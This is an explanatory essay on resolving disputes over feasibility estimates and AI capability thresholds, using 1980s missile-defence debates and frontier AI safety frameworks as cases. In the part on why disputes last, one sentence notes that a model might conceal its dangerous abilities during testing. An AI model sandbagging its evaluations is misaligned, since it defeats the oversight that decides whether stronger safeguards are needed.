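# Resolving disputes over technical feasibility and capability thresholds

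## What the disputants are disagreeing about

Governments and companies often have to decide whether a machine can do something before anyone has seen it done. A government considering a missile shield wants to know whether it would work. A company with a new AI model wants to know whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Experts give very different answers, and many of them have a stake in the answer. People in arms control, earthquake engineering and other fields have developed ways to narrow these disputes, and since about 2023 AI developers have needed them too.

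A *feasibility estimate* is a judgement, usually with numbers, of whether someone can build a system that meets a stated requirement. Missile defence provides an example. In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Department of Defense set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to research ways of doing so. At the request of two congressional committees, Congress's own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, published an assessment, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). The report considers a defence against 20,000 Soviet warheads in four layers, each attacking missiles or warheads at a different point in their flight. If each layer stops 80 percent of what reaches it and fails independently of the others, the share that gets through all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent, which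 is 32 warheads.

A *capability threshold* is a defined level of ability that triggers an action, such as stronger safeguards, once an AI model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most developers' biological thresholds are slight variations on a single one: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Arguments over these thresholds divide into the same kinds of disagreement as the argument over the missile estimate, even though that estimate concerned something nobody had built and a developer can usually test the model in question.

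### Criterion, model, inputs and burden of proof

Every such estimate has three parts. The *criterion* is the rule for what counts as success. The *model* (not an AI model) is the calculation that combines the numbers into an answer. The *inputs* are the numbers themselves. In the missile example, the criterion was that no more than one or two warheads in a thousand should get through, the model was the multiplication of four independent leak rates, and the inputs were the 80 percent figures and the size of the attack. A fourth element, the *burden of proof*, lies outside the calculation and determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

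To illustrate the difference, suppose an island clinic wants to use two drones of its own to bring blood from the mainland. It needs one flight a day, on at least 98 percent of days. An analyst named Weber thinks the plan will work. He estimates that each drone is ready to fly on 90 percent of days, so both are out of action on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of days and the clinic gets its blood on the other 99 percent. A second analyst, Ortiz, thinks the plan will fail.

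Ortiz may be disputing the criterion. Weber's 99 percent leaves the clinic without blood on three or four days a year, and she may think an emergency supply has to work on 99.9 percent of days. Weber's arithmetic is correct, and testing the drones would not settle this disagreement, because the two require different levels of reliability.

Or she may accept the 98 percent and all of Weber's numbers, but object to how he combined them. He multiplied as though the drones broke down independently. If high wind grounds both drones on 5 percent of days, each can still be ready on 90 percent of days, but the clinic gets blood on only about 94.7 percent of days.

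Or she may accept the criterion and the multiplication but think that drones in salt air will be ready on 80 percent of days. That gives 96 percent, and the plan fails again.

Suppose this last disagreement is the real one, and the clinic pays for a trial. One drone is ready on 26 days out of 30, about 87 percent. A drone with a true rate of either 80 or 90 percent could easily produce that result. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The clinic will buy the drones if Ortiz has to show that the service won't meet the requirement, but not if Weber has to show that it will.

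Two techniques help identify which part is in dispute. A *reference case* is an agreed set of inputs on which every party runs its calculation, whether or not it believes them. If Weber and Ortiz both put in 90 percent and still get 99 and 94.7, the remaining gap comes from their models, and they can check the wind records. (Physicists who disagreed in the 1980s about how many laser satellites a missile defence would need also had to separate differences in inputs from differences in models.) *Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs, one or several at a time, to see how far the answer moves. Weber's answer drops below 98 percent when readiness falls below about 86 percent, which is the *break-even value*, the point at which the conclusion changes. Ortiz therefore only needs to persuade others that readiness is below about 86 percent, rather than that it is 80. The trial result of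 87 settled little because it was so close to the break-even value.

The same exercise makes the four-layer missile defence look less reliable than the 99.8 percent figure suggests. If one layer fails completely and the other three perform as planned, 160 warheads get through instead of 32. If all the layers rely on the same sensors and computers, their failure rates can't simply be multiplied together, and the Office of Technology Assessment gave its figure on the condition that the layers did not share this equipment.

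People in a dispute seldom say which part of the question they disagree about, and they may not know. When the Office of Technology Assessment examined the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, it traced some of the disagreement to different guesses about cost and the rate of technical progress. It put more weight on different views of how valuable a defence would be and how well it had to work to be worth having. That is largely a dispute over the criterion, which better data on lasers would not have settled. Protecting some missile silos well enough to complicate a Soviet attack looked possible with technology that engineers already understood fairly well, but protecting nearly every city from an unrestricted attack did not look feasible. Two people who agreed on all the engineering could therefore disagree about whether the defence would work if one was thinking of silos and the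 other of cities.

Its analysts acknowledged that they had not shown whether a large defence was affordable, and they left the task of producing credible cost estimates to those who believed it was.

### Thresholds for AI models

Frontier AI safety frameworks set out how the developers of the most advanced AI models will test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine contain capability thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research.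 When a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to guard the model's weights (the files a thief would need to run it) more tightly and restrict what users can get out of it. Most of the frameworks also provide for halting release or further development if those protections are not ready.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it plans no release.

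Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that the Californian law carries fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

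The promises also change. Anthropic's older policy tied each capability level to required protections and included a commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 rewrite as the most significant so far. In the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and explains that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

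Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the threshold's wording, which is often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because the companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scoring criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice, so low scores were to be expected. The vagueness still matters because two honest readers can disagree about whether the same test result meets the threshold.

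A threshold stated in numbers can still be ambiguous. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. An earlier draft of the second test left unclear whether it meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April to specify the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, a year at double the rate brings two years' worth, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), but doubling researchers' productivity could bring far less.

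The calculation is less certain here than in missile defence, which at least has a formula, though multiplying four leak rates may be too simple. Nobody has an accepted formula for turning a model's test scores into the odds that a novice with its help would succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and attributes this to the speed of technical change.

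The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, and developers usually express it through a *rule-out*, which is evidence strong enough to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. An older Anthropic policy contained a simple one, a test of whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed could not automate AI research, which is much harder, so failure was enough to rule out the higher threshold. Such a rule works only while models keep failing. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but added that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

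Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. Although OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do this, it responded by pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. If the rule had required proof of the capability first, the same preliminary results would not have triggered these measures.

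### Why the disputes last

The most obvious reason for disagreement is that the system does not exist yet. In 1985 there was no official design for a missile defence, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that without one it was impossible to estimate feasibility or cost. Many of the candidate technologies had to improve by factors of ten before anyone could use them in a weapon. Building the system would not have ended the argument either, because nobody could have given it a full operational test. AI developers do have a model to test, but their judgments about thresholds can also rely on forecasts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

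An opponent can also change the inputs. A defence would have had about 700 seconds to attack Soviet missiles of the time before they finished releasing their warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that faster-burning rockets and quicker release could cut that to about 50 seconds, but would reduce each missile's payload by perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Measurements in 1985 could not have settled the figure, because it depended on a choice that Soviet planners had yet to make. People who want to misuse an AI model similarly adapt to its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also mention that a model might conceal its dangerous abilities during testing.

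Some of the relevant evidence is also secret. Part of the discussion of whether American sensors could tell warheads from decoys went into a classified annex. With AI, the companies hold most of the evidence. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes a review that METR carried out at Anthropic's invitation, with access to internal data and staff. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the review's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Those may well be good reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether they cover everything the company held back.

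The people making the estimates also have a stake in them. The advisory panel for the 1985 assessment included executives from Lockheed and Martin Marietta, which stood to win missile and space business, and Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary who had publicly opposed the programme. An AI developer usually makes the *capability determination*, the formal decision on whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders have disputed several of these. Such interests can affect an estimate without anyone lying. If Weber works for the firm that sells the drones, he can get to 99 percent by choosing, from the readiness figures he could honestly defend, the one that suits his employer, and Ortiz can get to 96 percent the same way if she works for the ferry company.

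## Agreeing on what would count as attainable

The first step in settling a dispute like the one over the clinic's drones is to write a criterion both sides accept, before either gives a number. Once Weber has said 99 percent and Ortiz has said 96, each knows which wording helps their case and will argue for it.

The clinic wanted one flight a day on at least 98 percent of days, but that target doesn't specify which days count. Suppose fog closes the mainland airfield on 20 days a year. Weber could leave those days out because no drone could have flown. Ortiz could count them because patients still needed blood, and then the service couldn't reach 95 percent, however reliable the drones were.

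### What the criterion has to specify

A criterion needs a performance level, the conditions of use, the opponent if there is one, a cost limit, a date, the evidence both sides will accept, and the name of whoever declares the result. People usually write down the performance level and forget some of the rest.

Missile defence, unlike blood delivery, has an opponent, so its criterion has to give the size of the attack and the countermeasures open to the attacker. A shield that stops the missiles of 1985 could fail against faster-burning ones. With AI misuse, the opponent is the person using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the cyber thresholds of eight developers side by side. The one from the start-up Magic describes its opponent unusually well, covering skill, time and budget. Part of it concerns a malicious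 actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The threshold leaves the performance level open, since "substantial" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent.

The cost limit alone can decide whether something counts as attainable. In 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the Reagan administration, proposed that adding to a missile defence should cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome the addition. A defence that worked perfectly could still fail that test. The date also matters, because Weber may be thinking of drones that go on sale next year while Ortiz is thinking of the ones the clinic could buy today.

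Over a full year, 98 percent allows seven missed days. A service with a true long-run rate of exactly 98 percent would still miss eight or more days in nearly half of all years, so Weber and Ortiz should decide in advance whether a bad year counts as failure. They also need someone neutral to announce the result. AI developers mostly announce their own results, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that company's rules for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

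A full criterion for the clinic might read as follows. Two drones of a named model, flown by clinic staff, will bring at least two litres of blood a day on 358 of the 365 days from 1 March, including days of fog and wind, for under $200,000. The mainland hospital's pharmacist will declare the result, using the hospital's delivery log as evidence. Weber and Ortiz can still disagree about whether the drones will meet this criterion, but they will agree on what would count as meeting it.

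### Two different missile defences

Much of the argument over the Strategic Defense Initiative lacked this kind of agreement. Critics judged the programme against Reagan's goal, which implied a nearly perfect shield over the whole population. Many supporters were arguing for a partial shield that would strengthen deterrence. If Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying American missiles in their silos, they would have less reason to strike first.

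Suppose a defence stops half of all warheads, and the Soviet Union aims two at each of 1,000 silos. A silo survives if the defence stops both warheads, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the time. About 250 missiles therefore remain for a counterattack, which meets the supporters' goal. If the same defence faces 20,000 warheads aimed at cities and other targets across the country, 10,000 get through, so it does not meet the critics' goal.

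Technical disputes, such as whether sensors could tell warheads from decoys, would have remained even with an agreed goal, but without one nobody could say how good the sensors needed to be. Both sides also had some reason to leave the goal vague. Supporters could attract more backing by promising to protect everyone than by promising to protect silos, and opponents could refute the broader promise more easily.

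### How three developers word their thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. Some of the wording it quotes was out of date when the paper appeared in July. Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds for novel weapons in May and for AI research on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the wording quoted from the previous version but adds some lower "tracked" levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still applying the Critical cyber threshold on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met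 that threshold.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
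| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Upper: replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | Main level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked level: the same actors, with significant but not severe harm | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human help |
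| Automated AI research | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The three companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, where all of them have in mind someone without expert skills or great resources. They still measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's upper threshold gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. Amazon's cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues also list, uses whatever other tools are public, so its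 baseline moves as new tools are released. Each new model can then look like a small improvement on the last, even after many small improvements have added up to a large one.

Until May, Anthropic's upper biological threshold was loosely worded. It covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the report Anthropic published with the model), in which the company conceded that, read literally, many models already gave significant help. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. An outsider who applied the published wording would have concluded that it had. The May version defines the specialist as one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world, and the team as one with, for example,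 millions of dollars and recent PhDs. It sets a higher bar for the model but a lower one for the weapon, which now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19.

OpenAI's High cyber threshold has a smaller ambiguity of the same kind. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold requires automation, though a model might greatly speed up human hackers well before it automates their work. But the threshold refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which could mean that automation is only an example. Two people could therefore test the same model, agree on how much it helped a skilled hacker, and still disagree about whether it met the threshold.

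### Outcomes and capabilities

A capability-based threshold describes what a model can do, while an outcome-based threshold describes the harm that would follow. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's threshold is capability-based and Google DeepMind's is outcome-based, so the same model can meet one and not the other. For example, a model that finds and exploits flaws in ordinary business software by itself would meet OpenAI's High threshold. To find that the model meets its own threshold, Google DeepMind would also have to conclude that this ability adds severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. It might not conclude this if software makers patch the flaws quickly or if criminals are already short of ways to launder stolen money. Google DeepMind can't cite its own safeguards as a reason that the threshold isn't met, because it first assesses each model as though it had none.

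Developers can test for capabilities before release, which is a considerable advantage, but a list of abilities may omit a dangerous one or include one that does little harm in practice. Defining a threshold by its outcome addresses the harm directly, but it requires calculating expected harm, which needs estimates of how many people would attack and how often they would succeed. Meta tries to connect the two by starting with an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. It then describes a scenario that leads there and names an ability to test for, such as solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional.

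The differences had practical effects in April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy required no response, though the company could still act voluntarily. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but said the right threshold was unclear. It dropped the subject in the February 2026 rewrite.

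### Measuring the rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose replacing words like "substantially" with a measured break in the pace of progress. They compare the two thresholds that contain numbers. Anthropic's second test, doubling the normal rate for a year, gives one extra year's worth of progress. OpenAI's threshold, five times the normal rate for "several months", gives four extra months' worth every month, which also adds up to an extra year if "several" means three. As the common minimum, they choose the faster version, AI progress of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months, because producing the same gain in less time takes a more capable model.

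To apply this, they first need a measure of progress, and they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score. Next, they fit a line to a company's past scores over a fixed period, such as 2024. The slope is the baseline rate, *r*₀. The period has to stay fixed, because a baseline that kept updating would absorb any steady acceleration. Finally, they compare the company's newest leading model with its most recent leading model from at least three months earlier:

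*r* = (*C*new − *C*old) / (*t*new − *t*old)

Here *C* is a model's score and *t* is its release date. The company has crossed the threshold if *r* / *r*₀ is 5 or more.

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 161. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so the comparison goes back to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos and scored 145. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 a year. The ratio is about 2.7, so Mythos did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175.

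A great merit of the method is that two opponents with the same scores will get the same answer, but it is less clear whether that answer is right. The two companies' thresholds match only for one particular pair of speeds and durations. A company that progressed at three times the trend for a whole year would gain two extra years of progress. That is more than Anthropic's numerical test requires, but the company would never trigger the proposed threshold.

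The ratio also can't show what caused an acceleration, which might come from a company buying more computers. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for this where data exist, but they argue that unusually fast progress justifies caution whatever its cause, since it brings the other dangers closer. That is a reasonable argument for a different threshold, one about AI progress in general.

They also acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking. Mythos could not have contributed to the research that produced it, so its score is a poor guide to how much it will speed up the next model. Anthropic's wording also covers acceleration that the company expects. A company could also delay a release to lower its apparent rate, unless auditors could see its models earlier. The scores themselves are shaky because Anthropic calculated the ones for Mythos from its own selection of tests, which makes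 them hard to compare with Epoch AI's, and the baseline in the example rests on just two models.

Anthropic revised its own version of the test in July. The April wording compared progress with what the company would expect without much help from AI. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research, but progress would otherwise have fallen by half because good ideas were running out. The overall pace stays the same, yet this would have counted as a doubling under the April wording. Anthropic decided that it should not count, because a constant pace does not suggest that runaway progress is near. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. This brings the test closer to a measured break in trend, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting it. The alternative test, replacing all research staff, might also be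 met late, and METR has objected to a criterion of full automation.

### For and against common thresholds

The main argument for common thresholds is that a company with a weak threshold pressures the others to weaken theirs. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its protections would be effective for society only if other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2026, OpenAI argued for common measurements in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Outsiders could also check several companies by the same procedure if the companies shared a threshold.

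One objection is that this would lock in tests while the science is still immature. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. It has had to correct its research threshold twice since February, and several companies and a regulator would presumably have taken longer to agree on those corrections than Anthropic took to make them alone.

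Anterola and colleagues reply that they want only a common minimum, which any company may exceed. This answers part of the objection, since a developer with a better test can keep using it. But a minimum based on a poor measurement is still poor for every company that does only what is required. Anterola and colleagues also look for wording that all three companies have already accepted, so the result tends to follow the least demanding company. A minimum therefore needs a scheduled revision date and a rule for replacing the test without renegotiating the definition of the danger.

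Their cyber proposal shows how easily a drafting error could become standard. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it completed the 32-step attack, using a fixed amount of computing power, at a rate distinguishable from zero. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval (a range of plausible true rates) to be above zero. But with the statistical method they name, one success in ten attempts meets that condition, so the precaution has no effect. If the lower end had to exceed 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten. Mythos, with six, would still trigger the safeguards, but GPT-5.5, with two, would not.

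For biological weapons, they don't propose a working minimum. There is no existing test that covers every stage from planning to release, has been checked by several organisations, and is still hard enough to tell models apart. They say a minimum would mainly have to measure how much a model helps with obtaining, preparing and delivering the agent, and they leave the number blank until experts have estimated it.

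## Putting both estimates on the same inputs

Two parties can accept the same criterion and still produce estimates that differ twentyfold. To find out why, they first list every input each used. They run both calculations on a reference case and correct any errors. Then they swap the remaining inputs one at a time to see how much of the gap each explains. Finally, they work out the break-even values and write down the inputs they still disagree on.

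Physicists went through most of these steps in 1984 and 1985, though publicly, out of order and often rudely, when they argued over how many laser satellites it would take to stop a Soviet missile attack. The satellites would attack missiles during the few minutes when their rockets were still burning. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 missiles and could launch them all at once. Because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, most would be out of range during the launch, and the United States would have to pay for those too. At a billion dollars per satellite, it might be able to afford 100 of them but not 2,400.

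### From 2,400 satellites to 79

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Space-Based Missile Defense*, published in March 1984, estimated that the defence would need 2,400 laser satellites, even if it worked perfectly and the Soviet Union did nothing to counter it. In December, Robert Jastrow, a physicist who supported the programme, pointed out in *The War Against "Star Wars"* (1984) that the group had since cut its estimate to 800 and then to 300. He compared these figures with the 160 given in Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), a paper for the Office of Technology Assessment, and the 90 given by computer studies at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory. Jastrow concluded that the Union of Concerned Scientists had exaggerated by a factor of about 25.

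Richard Garwin, who helped produce the 2,400 figure, later produced one of 79. Simon Worden, an officer at Strategic Defense Initiative headquarters, contrasted the two numbers in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), a page of readers' letters in Physics Today, and wrote that all the errors had been on the critics' side. In *Making nuclear war obsolete* (1986), Garwin explains what he and his colleagues assumed each time. The drop came partly from correcting mistakes and partly from changing the question.

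### Listing the inputs

Each of these estimates depends on how long a laser needs to destroy one missile. The laser works by heating the missile's skin. The missile's *hardness*, *J*, is the energy that each square centimetre can absorb before the missile fails. The laser's *brightness*, *B*, is the power it can concentrate into a given angle. The beam spreads as it travels, so at twice the distance the same power covers four times the area. The time needed to destroy a missile at distance *R* is therefore

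*t* = *J* × *R*² / *B*

Carter considered a 20-megawatt laser with a mirror 10 metres across. At a distance of 4,000 km, its beam makes a spot 1.3 metres wide, with an area of about 13,000 square centimetres, and each square centimetre receives about 1.5 kilowatts. A missile with a hardness of 10 kilojoules per square centimetre lasts 10 / 1.5, or about 7 seconds. At 2,000 km, it lasts a quarter of that time, about 1.7 seconds.

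The next step is to scale the calculation from one missile to 1,400. Carter assumed that Soviet missiles would burn for 180 seconds and that the defence would need the first 30 to confirm the attack, leaving 150 seconds to shoot. If the average shot takes 1.7 seconds, each laser can destroy about 90 missiles, so the defence needs about 15 lasers within range. Carter's satellites occupy 32 positions around the Earth, of which about three are near the Soviet missile fields at any moment. The fleet therefore has to be 32 / 3, or 10.7, times as large as the number within range, or 160 satellites.

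This calculation has about a dozen inputs, including the laser's power, the missiles' hardness, burn time, and location, and the height of the satellites' orbits. Another input is the *retarget time*, the time a laser takes to swing from one missile to the next. It is easy to miss because Carter set it to zero.

Carter also changed the inputs one at a time. Twice as many missiles would require 320 satellites, putting all the missiles in one region would require 500, and making them six times as hard would require 960. Missiles that burned out much faster would require between 800 and 1,600. A laser 100 times as bright would cut the fleet to between 20 and 30. For missiles that burned as slowly as the largest Soviet ones of the day, about five minutes, Carter calculated 90 satellites. Livermore's figure was also 90, but for faster-burning missiles, so the match is a coincidence.

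The main estimates rested on the following assumptions.

| Estimate for about 1,400 missiles | Satellites | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists, March 1984 | 2,400 | Hardness of 20 kilojoules per square centimetre; 100 seconds to shoot; satellites spread evenly around the globe; every shot at 3,000 km |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, April 1984 | 700 (Garwin) or 800 (Jastrow) | As above, but with orbits that favour the latitudes of the missile fields |
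| Union of Concerned Scientists, August 1984 | 300 | As in April, but with shorter shots at closer missiles |
| Carter, April 1984 | 160 | Hardness of 10; 150 seconds to shoot; average shot at 2,000 km |
| Livermore, 1984 | 90 | Hardness of 10; 150 seconds to shoot; computer simulation |
| Garwin, 1985 | 79 | Satellites at zero altitude |

Jastrow told readers that all the studies he compared assumed the same laser power and mirror. That was nearly true, but they differed on hardness and on the time available. He also took the falling numbers as corrections approaching the right answer, around 100. His series ended with 162, from a report that Garwin finished in December 1984. The 79 that Worden quoted is for satellites at zero altitude, where none can orbit, so it is a poor guide to a real fleet.

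### Running one reference case

The Union of Concerned Scientists' first calculation is easy to convert to Carter's inputs. It treated every shot as though it took place at the same distance, so its answer rises in proportion to hardness and falls in proportion to the laser's power and the time available. Its laser had 25 megawatts to Carter's 20. The conversion is

2,400 × (10 / 20) × (100 / 150) × (25 / 20) = 1,000

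In 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment published results for almost the same inputs from a computer model supplied by Christopher Cunningham, an analyst at Livermore. With satellites at 1,000 km and instant retargeting, the answer was 108. Different inputs therefore explain a factor of 2.4 in the gap between the critics' original estimate and Livermore's model, and the remaining factor of about nine comes from the critics' calculation itself.

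The same conversion turns the corrected figure of 300 into 125. This is approximate, because the simple proportions do not hold exactly when the calculation includes shots at different distances. Even so, the critics' corrected method now differs by only about 15 percent from the 108 given by the model from a laboratory that favoured the programme. Bethe, Garwin and four colleagues, who replied to Jastrow in March 1985, said that their 300 was consistent with Carter's 160 after allowing for the inputs, and the arithmetic supports this. Carter's figure is still about 50 percent larger than the model's, probably because he guessed the average distance of a shot, whereas the model tracked each satellite.

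A smaller dispute in the same exchange shows how quickly a reference case can settle a disagreement. Jastrow had written that eight tons of shielding would leave the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, unable to carry any of its ten warheads. Garwin replied that the missile would lose only about a quarter of them. Each side accused the other of an elementary mistake, and the general in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative had his contractors check the calculations and declared Garwin wrong. Two readers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Anthony and Park, then calculated both versions using Garwin's own rocket equation. They found that the missile would lose 1.14 tons of payload, or three warheads, if all the shielding was on the first stage, and 3.98 tons, or all ten warheads, if the shielding was spread over the whole missile.

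Neither of them had made the mistake that the other alleged, at least in these calculations. They had put the shielding in different places. The dispute was now much narrower than whether one of the country's best-known physicists could calculate correctly. It was about whether Soviet engineers would leave the upper stage unshielded. Anthony and Park thought this unlikely, since the first stage burns low in the atmosphere, where lasers have trouble reaching it.

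### Finding the errors

The 2,400 figure did contain errors, and the critics admitted it. Garwin describes two changes. The original estimate assumed that the satellites were spread evenly around the globe, which leaves many of them over places with no missiles. Tilting the orbits at 60 degrees to the equator triples the firepower over the Soviet missile fields, and this cut the number to about 700. (Jastrow gives a different reason for this step: the group had forgotten how widely the missile fields were spread.) The second change accounted for a laser's ability to destroy a nearby missile much faster than a distant one, and it cut the number to 300.

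Bethe and his colleagues said they had corrected the figure in public within five weeks and that it had hardly affected their case, which relied more on how easily the Soviet Union could attack or evade the satellites. But according to Jastrow, months later the magazine *Science 84* was still printing the old figure of 2,400. He also complained that the group never told Congress that its correction made the defence much cheaper. This complaint seems reasonable, because people who have already used a number need to hear how the correction affects the conclusion.

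Jastrow noticed that the critics' errors all made the defence look worse, but he didn't accuse them of dishonesty. He suggested that theorists check an answer less carefully when it agrees with what they expected, and these theorists had expected the defence to be impractical.

The explanation is plausible, but it also applies to supporters. Gregory Canavan at Los Alamos, another government weapons laboratory, had calculated that the fleet would need 144 satellites. According to Garwin, Canavan had also spread his satellites evenly around the globe, which made the fleet three times too large. Garwin said Canavan had also made it three times too small by averaging the rates at which a laser destroys missiles at different distances, instead of adding up the times.

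Suppose a laser has two missiles to destroy. One takes 1 second, and the other, three times as far away, takes 9. The laser needs 10 seconds for both, so it destroys 0.2 missiles a second. Averaging the two rates, 1 per second and 1/9 per second, gives 0.56, nearly three times the actual rate.

Garwin was an opponent, so his account needs some corroboration, which a later report from the supporters' side provides. Canavan and Hammond (1988), in *Constellation Sizing for Modest Directed Energy Platforms*, average the times and include a factor of about three for concentrating the orbits. Anyone who had checked only Canavan's original total would have found it close to Carter's 160 and probably accepted it. Each side therefore needs to see the other's working as well as its answer.

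### Dividing the gap between inputs

The Office of Technology Assessment used Cunningham's model to show how the size of the fleet changed with each input. It wrote that no size was "correct", since every answer assumed something about a laser and an attack that did not exist. In its standard case, the Soviet Union launched 1,404 missiles from 12 sites at the worst possible moment for the defence, which had to destroy every one. The model ignored satellites that were broken or under repair.

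The exercise showed that some inputs mattered too little to argue about. Sending the satellites over the poles, or allowing for the angle at which the beam struck the missile, changed the fleet size by less than 20 percent. The effect of altitude depended on the retarget time. With instant retargeting, raising the satellites from 300 to 1,000 km increased the fleet from 80 to 108, because the shots were longer. When retargeting took three seconds, the same change reduced the fleet from 396 to 336. The lasers then spent most of their time turning, so longer shots mattered less than the extra missiles each satellite could see from higher up.

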